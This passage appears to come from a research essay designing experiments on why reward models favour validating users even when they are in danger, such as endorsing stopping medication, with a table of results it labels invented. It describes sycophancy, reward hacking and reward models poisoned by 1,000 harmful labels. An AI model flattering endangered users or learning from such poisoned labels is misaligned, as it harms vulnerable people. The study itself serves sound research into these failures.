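The two replies should be equally long, warm and fluent. In the medication case, "That took courage. Trust your own judgement" could be paired with a short, kind correction such as "That sounds frightening. Please ring your prescriber." Researchers can match fluency by comparing the per-word probability that the starting model assigns to each reply. A language-model judge can confirm which reply endorses the user if it is instructed, much as in Blank and colleagues' work, to count politeness and praise as agreement only when they endorse the content of the user's view.

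The amount of data the experiment needs is hard to predict. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on random subsets, the rate at which it gave up correct answers rose only from 12.5% to 14.3% after 10,000 comparisons, but reached 33.0% after 100,000. A small experiment could easily miss such a slow effect. Blatant labels work much faster. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 1,000 of them were enough to reverse the reward models' preferences.

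Heavy relabelling could also make the models worse in general. After Blank and colleagues reversed the labels on half the OLMo 3 data, the trained model scored 39.3% on a general knowledge test, compared with 57.7% under the original labels, and 21% of its answers were unreadable. Their reversed labels favoured replies from a far weaker model, so reversal should do less damage when one model has written both replies. Still, researchers should check that all 45 reward models are about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons.

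### An invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. They show reward gaps for the two people in the running example, and each medication figure represents an average over several hundred similar prompts. None of the dangerous training comparisons involves delusions or medication.

| Labels on dangerous comparisons | Medication gap, validation wins 50% of safe comparisons | Medication gap, validation wins 80% | Change (T) | Harassment gap, 50% and 80% |
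|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | 0.0 and +1.3 |
| Favour correction | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 and +1.2 |
| Favour validation | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 and +1.4 |

In the top row, the reward model's training data contains no dangerous comparisons. Changing only the labels on the safe comparisons turns a slight preference for the correction into a clear preference for endorsing the decision to stop the medicine. This would be strong evidence for the transfer hypothesis.

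With evenly split safe labels and no dangerous ones, nothing in the preference data favours validation, so the −0.3 gap comes mostly from the starting model. If the gap had been +0.6 and had stayed there when the safe labels changed, inheritance from the starting model would be the better explanation.

When the training data includes dangerous comparisons, switching their labels from correction to validation raises the medication gap by 2.8 points in both columns, about nine times the effect of the safe labels. A developer with these results should start by collecting dangerous comparisons that favour correction, because transfer from the safe comparisons makes the gap positive only when there are no such comparisons.

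Distinguishing the two smaller changes from chance requires enough seeds. If the average gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/5), or about 0.13. A change of 0.9 is about seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but a change of 0.3 is only a little over two. Twenty runs per condition would halve the standard error. Using the same seeds in every condition should also help, because some of the chance variation cancels.

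### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Effect of more safe labels favouring validation on the dangerous gap | Further result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Rises | Still rises when the message states the danger |
| Rater preference | No change | Gap follows the labels on dangerous comparisons |
| Inheritance | No change | Gap differs between starting models trained on the same data |
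| Undetected danger | Rises | Gap falls sharply when the message states the danger |
| Mixed users | No change, unless safe and dangerous users send the same message | Gap changes when the prompt states what the user wants |
| Surface features | Rises only if the validating replies share wording, length or tone | Effect disappears with matched or reworded replies |
| Policy learning | No change, and the gap is negative | Policy validates in danger although the correction scores higher |
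| Noise | Rises in some runs and falls in others | Average effect approaches zero as runs accumulate |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The experiment estimates how much each contributes, so a large effect from raters' choices would not rule out a smaller effect from transfer.

Testing inheritance requires a second starting model. In their comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models, Christian and colleagues saved a copy every 1,000 training steps. The same method would suit validation because an inherited gap should shrink as training goes on, while a gap caused by transfer should grow, at least until the model learns the exception. The reward head starts with random weights, so the first few scores mean little. Researchers can instead measure the initial lean toward validation by comparing the probabilities the language model assigns to the validating reply and the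 correction.

### Parts of the design that researchers have run

The experiments in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* come closest. After training on 1,000 medical comparisons that favored the harmful reply, the Llama-based reward model preferred harmful advice in 99% of new medical pairs. It also preferred harmful advice in 55% to 100% of pairs in seven other fields, with relationships the lowest and home safety the highest. A reward model can therefore carry a preference from one subject to another. But these labels rewarded harm directly, so the result shows how raters' mistakes about one danger could spread to others. The experiments did not involve safe contexts. The effect also weakened on questions less like the training comparisons. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the harmful reply won only 17% of the time.

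The politeness model is a better parallel, because its training comparisons were all harmless. It scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of medical ones, up from zero. Training on harmless comparisons can therefore make a reward model somewhat worse at rejecting harm. However, politeness differs from validation, and the compressed scores may have made comparisons between similarly scored replies less reliable.

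Other researchers have planted phrases of agreement in the training data and tested the reward model itself, which Wang and colleagues did not do in their 80/20 experiment. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers during training. The researchers compared this model with an "oracle" trained on the same data without the phrase. When they changed how often the phrase accompanied a correct answer, the two models' performance differed by more than 0.15 in some cases. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a version with several levels of contamination. On natural examples, the ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate of those compared, particularly at high contamination. The oracle and the range of contamination levels are both useful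 design features, but these experiments varied whether a reply was correct, not whether the user deserved agreement.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the top row of the invented table, but with models that write replies. A model trained only on examples in which the user was right about arithmetic learned to confirm wrong solutions too, as in the similar experiment described earlier. A comparison model was trained on data that included corrections.

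They then found that adding the line "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, but not the test prompts, could prevent much of the model's tendency to confirm wrong solutions. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the line far less effective, so the method is fragile. Researchers could still adapt it for reward models by adding a note to every safe training prompt that the user's account is accurate, and leaving the note out of the test. If T fell, the model had probably tied its preference for validation to the note instead of to users in general.

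### Stating the danger and looking for it inside the model

If a reward model fails to detect danger, its scores can look like evidence of transfer. To test for this, researchers can state the danger in each test prompt by adding a sentence such as "The user has a psychotic illness, and nobody is plotting against them." In a control version, they add an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the medication gap becomes negative only when the danger is stated, the model had failed to detect it in the original prompt. Measuring T again with the danger stated gives the strictest test of transfer, since the model no longer has to infer the danger from hints.

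A probe can test whether the reward model represents danger at all. The probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell dangerous prompts from safe ones using only the model's internal representations. Researchers should fit it on some kinds of danger and test it on others, both before and after the model's preference training. If the probe succeeds before and fails after, preference training has weakened the model's distinction between dangerous and safe prompts.

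The probe's position matters. A reward head normally reads the representation of the last token (a word or piece of a word). In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the angle between harmful and sound replies at that position shrank from about 28° to 3.5° after training on harmful labels, and to about 4° after the politeness training. Averaged over the whole reply, the angle fell only from 28.8° to 22.5° after training on harmful labels. A probe at the last token might therefore find little of a distinction that survives elsewhere in the network. However, the politeness model still ranked nine in ten pairs correctly, so a small angle can be enough to tell the replies apart.

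Even if a probe succeeds, the reward head may not use what the probe found. To test this, researchers could shift the representations of safe prompts towards "danger" and check whether the gap falls. The results would probably be mixed, because removing an agreement direction worked inconsistently in *One Bias After Another*.

### Tracing a score to training examples

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining the model. For a reward head on fixed representations, the influence of a safe comparison won by validation on the dangerous gap is proportional to

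g D_d · H⁻¹ D_s

This is the earlier formula for a single training step, with H⁻¹ inserted to account for how the rest of the data would pull the weights back. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

In the worked example with one shared weight and 1,000 comparisons, adding one safe comparison in which the validating reply wins raises the gap everywhere by an estimated 0.0018. This method of estimation is accurate for such a small change but poor for a large one. Removing all 900 safe comparisons lowers the gap by an estimated 0.15, but retraining without them lowers it by 1.63.

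The formula has a different limitation in the version with a separate danger weight. It gives safe comparisons exactly zero influence on the dangerous gap, because a fully trained model would fit each context independently. Yet safe comparisons do raise that gap if training stops early. Practical methods add a constant to H that makes the estimate nonzero, but its size then depends partly on the constant. Influence functions can suggest which comparisons to examine, but researchers have to retrain the model to confirm their effect.

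Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used influence functions to study sycophancy in a reward model. They took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic reply. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on this data, then estimated how much each training comparison affected the model's loss on 171 test comparisons in which the preferred reply was helpful and objective.

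Ranking the comparisons by influence separated those with flipped labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.711, compared with about 0.6 for rankings based on unusual inputs or model uncertainty. Fifty test comparisons were enough, but the AUC was only 0.620 in a check that used test comparisons from another dataset. Min and colleagues warn that the estimation error may grow with model size.

Their method found incorrect labels. Under the transfer hypothesis the labels are correct, and no published work appears to have used influence functions to look for harm from correct labels. Researchers could take test comparisons from dangerous contexts in which the correcting reply wins, then add up the influence of the safe and dangerous training comparisons separately. If raters caused the gap, most of the harmful influence should come from dangerous comparisons that the validating reply won. If transfer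 caused it, thousands of safe comparisons should each contribute a little. Filtering the OLMo 3 data failed, which suggests that influence spread this thinly may be impossible to remove example by example.

### Comparing scores with the policy's behaviour

To separate the reward model's faults from the policy's, researchers can start with a test that doesn't require training a policy. They sample 16 replies to each dangerous prompt from one unchanged language model, then select the reply that each of two reward models from the main experiment scores highest. If one reward model's selected replies endorse the user more often than the other's, the difference must come from the reward models.

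The next step is to train a policy against each reward model. If the reward model picks corrections from the 16 samples but the trained policy endorses delusions, the policy has probably generalised too far. To rule out reward hacking first, researchers should measure the gap again on replies the policy writes at the end of training.

This comparison needs reward models, because a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) may show a weak effect where a reward model trained on the same data shows a strong one. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* used the same 1,000 medical pairs for both methods. The Llama reward model preferred harmful advice in 87.6% of test pairs, while the corresponding DPO model assigned the harmful reply a higher probability in 66.8%. For Qwen, the figures were 91.5% and 30.0%.

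### Repairs as tests

A fix can help identify the cause when the explanations predict different side effects. One such fix is the reweighting that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, based on the claim's validity, the user's openness and the subject. In the worked example, suppose each dangerous comparison counts m times as much as a safe one. With a single shared weight, the gap reaches zero at m = 3. At m = 9, where the two groups carry equal total weight, the gap is −0.41 in both the dangerous case and the harassment case. With a separate danger weight, a fully trained model has a gap of +0.41 for safe comparisons and −1.39 for dangerous ones, whatever m is.

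Researchers can help separate these explanations by giving comparisons from dangerous contexts more weight in training, then measuring the score gap between validating and non-validating replies in both dangerous and safe contexts. If both gaps fall together, the model treats validation alike in the two contexts. If only the gap in dangerous contexts falls, the model can learn the exception, but the original training gave those cases too little weight. If raters favoured validation in dangerous contexts to begin with, the extra weight will leave that gap positive or raise it.

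Reweighting by validity may help little in the medication case, because nobody can check the claim. In the OLMo 3 data, exactly one reply endorsed an unverifiable claim in 822 pairs, and that reply won 49.6% of them. Giving such pairs more weight would shrink the gap towards zero but not reverse it.

Adding comparisons from dangerous cases in which correction wins should lower the gap under nearly every explanation, so a smaller gap alone would reveal little about the original cause. The 1,000 pairs that overturned preferences learned from 26 million comparisons show how easily new data can override old data of any kind. It would be more useful to measure how far the repair extends beyond the cases used in training. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) penalised sycophancy in a reward model that scores replies against a written rubric, training it on poems and mathematical solutions and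 testing it on arguments. The penalty made ratings less sensitive to users' stated opinions. A similar test for validation would add comparisons that favour correction about risky investments, then measure the gap for delusions.

Researchers also tried forcing the rubric's coefficients to have the right sign, so that undesirable behaviour could never earn reward. Validation has no single right sign, so this constraint would work for validation only if the rubric distinguished deserved from undeserved validation.

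The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose does depend on the context:

r_λ(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ A(x, y) 1{x ∈ X_false}

As before, A is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. The last factor is 1 for prompts that convey a false belief and 0 for all others. The smallest λ that stops optimisation from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

λ* = max{0, β ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies the policy would have written before this training, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 points above every correcting one, λ* is 0.5. Because a separate λ for each prompt would be expensive and might not suit new prompts, Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all false beliefs.

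The penalty only keeps agreement at its starting level, so a policy that endorsed 40% of delusions before this training would still endorse 40% afterwards. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. The related penalties that Zhang and colleagues tried worked only in some runs.

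The formula needs one detector for agreement and another for false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues discuss the first and warn that a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes. Suppose the second detector flags 80% of dangerous prompts and 10% of safe ones, and safe prompts are nine times as common. Of 1,000 prompts, it flags 80 dangerous and 90 safe, so most of the penalties apply to people who deserve support. If it flags the person who reported harassment, a λ of 1 changes the gap from +0.24 to −0.76. With β at 0.1, a fully optimized policy would divide the odds of validating that person by about 2,000.

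The penalty is weak evidence about causes, because it subtracts the same amount whatever produced the gap. It can still help identify a fault in the policy. If both detectors work and the policy still endorses more delusions than before, the reward is no longer a likely cause.

### Checking for cold replies

A repair that lowers the dangerous gap can also make a chatbot cold or suspicious. To check for this in the reward model, researchers can write warm and cold versions of both the validation and the correction for each test prompt. After a good repair, the warm correction should score highest in the medication case, and the warm validation should score highest in the harassment case. If the cold correction now scores higher than the warm one, the model has learned to penalise warmth.

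The trained policy needs a similar check over whole conversations. The FIGS benchmark, by Pulipaka and colleagues, has 390 scenarios that test for sycophancy and 110 that test whether a model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and leaves decisions to the user. It also penalises a model that does not revise its answer when the user provides good evidence. The repair has overcorrected if the person who reported harassment shows the chatbot a written admission from the colleague and the chatbot still tells them they may have misread the situation.
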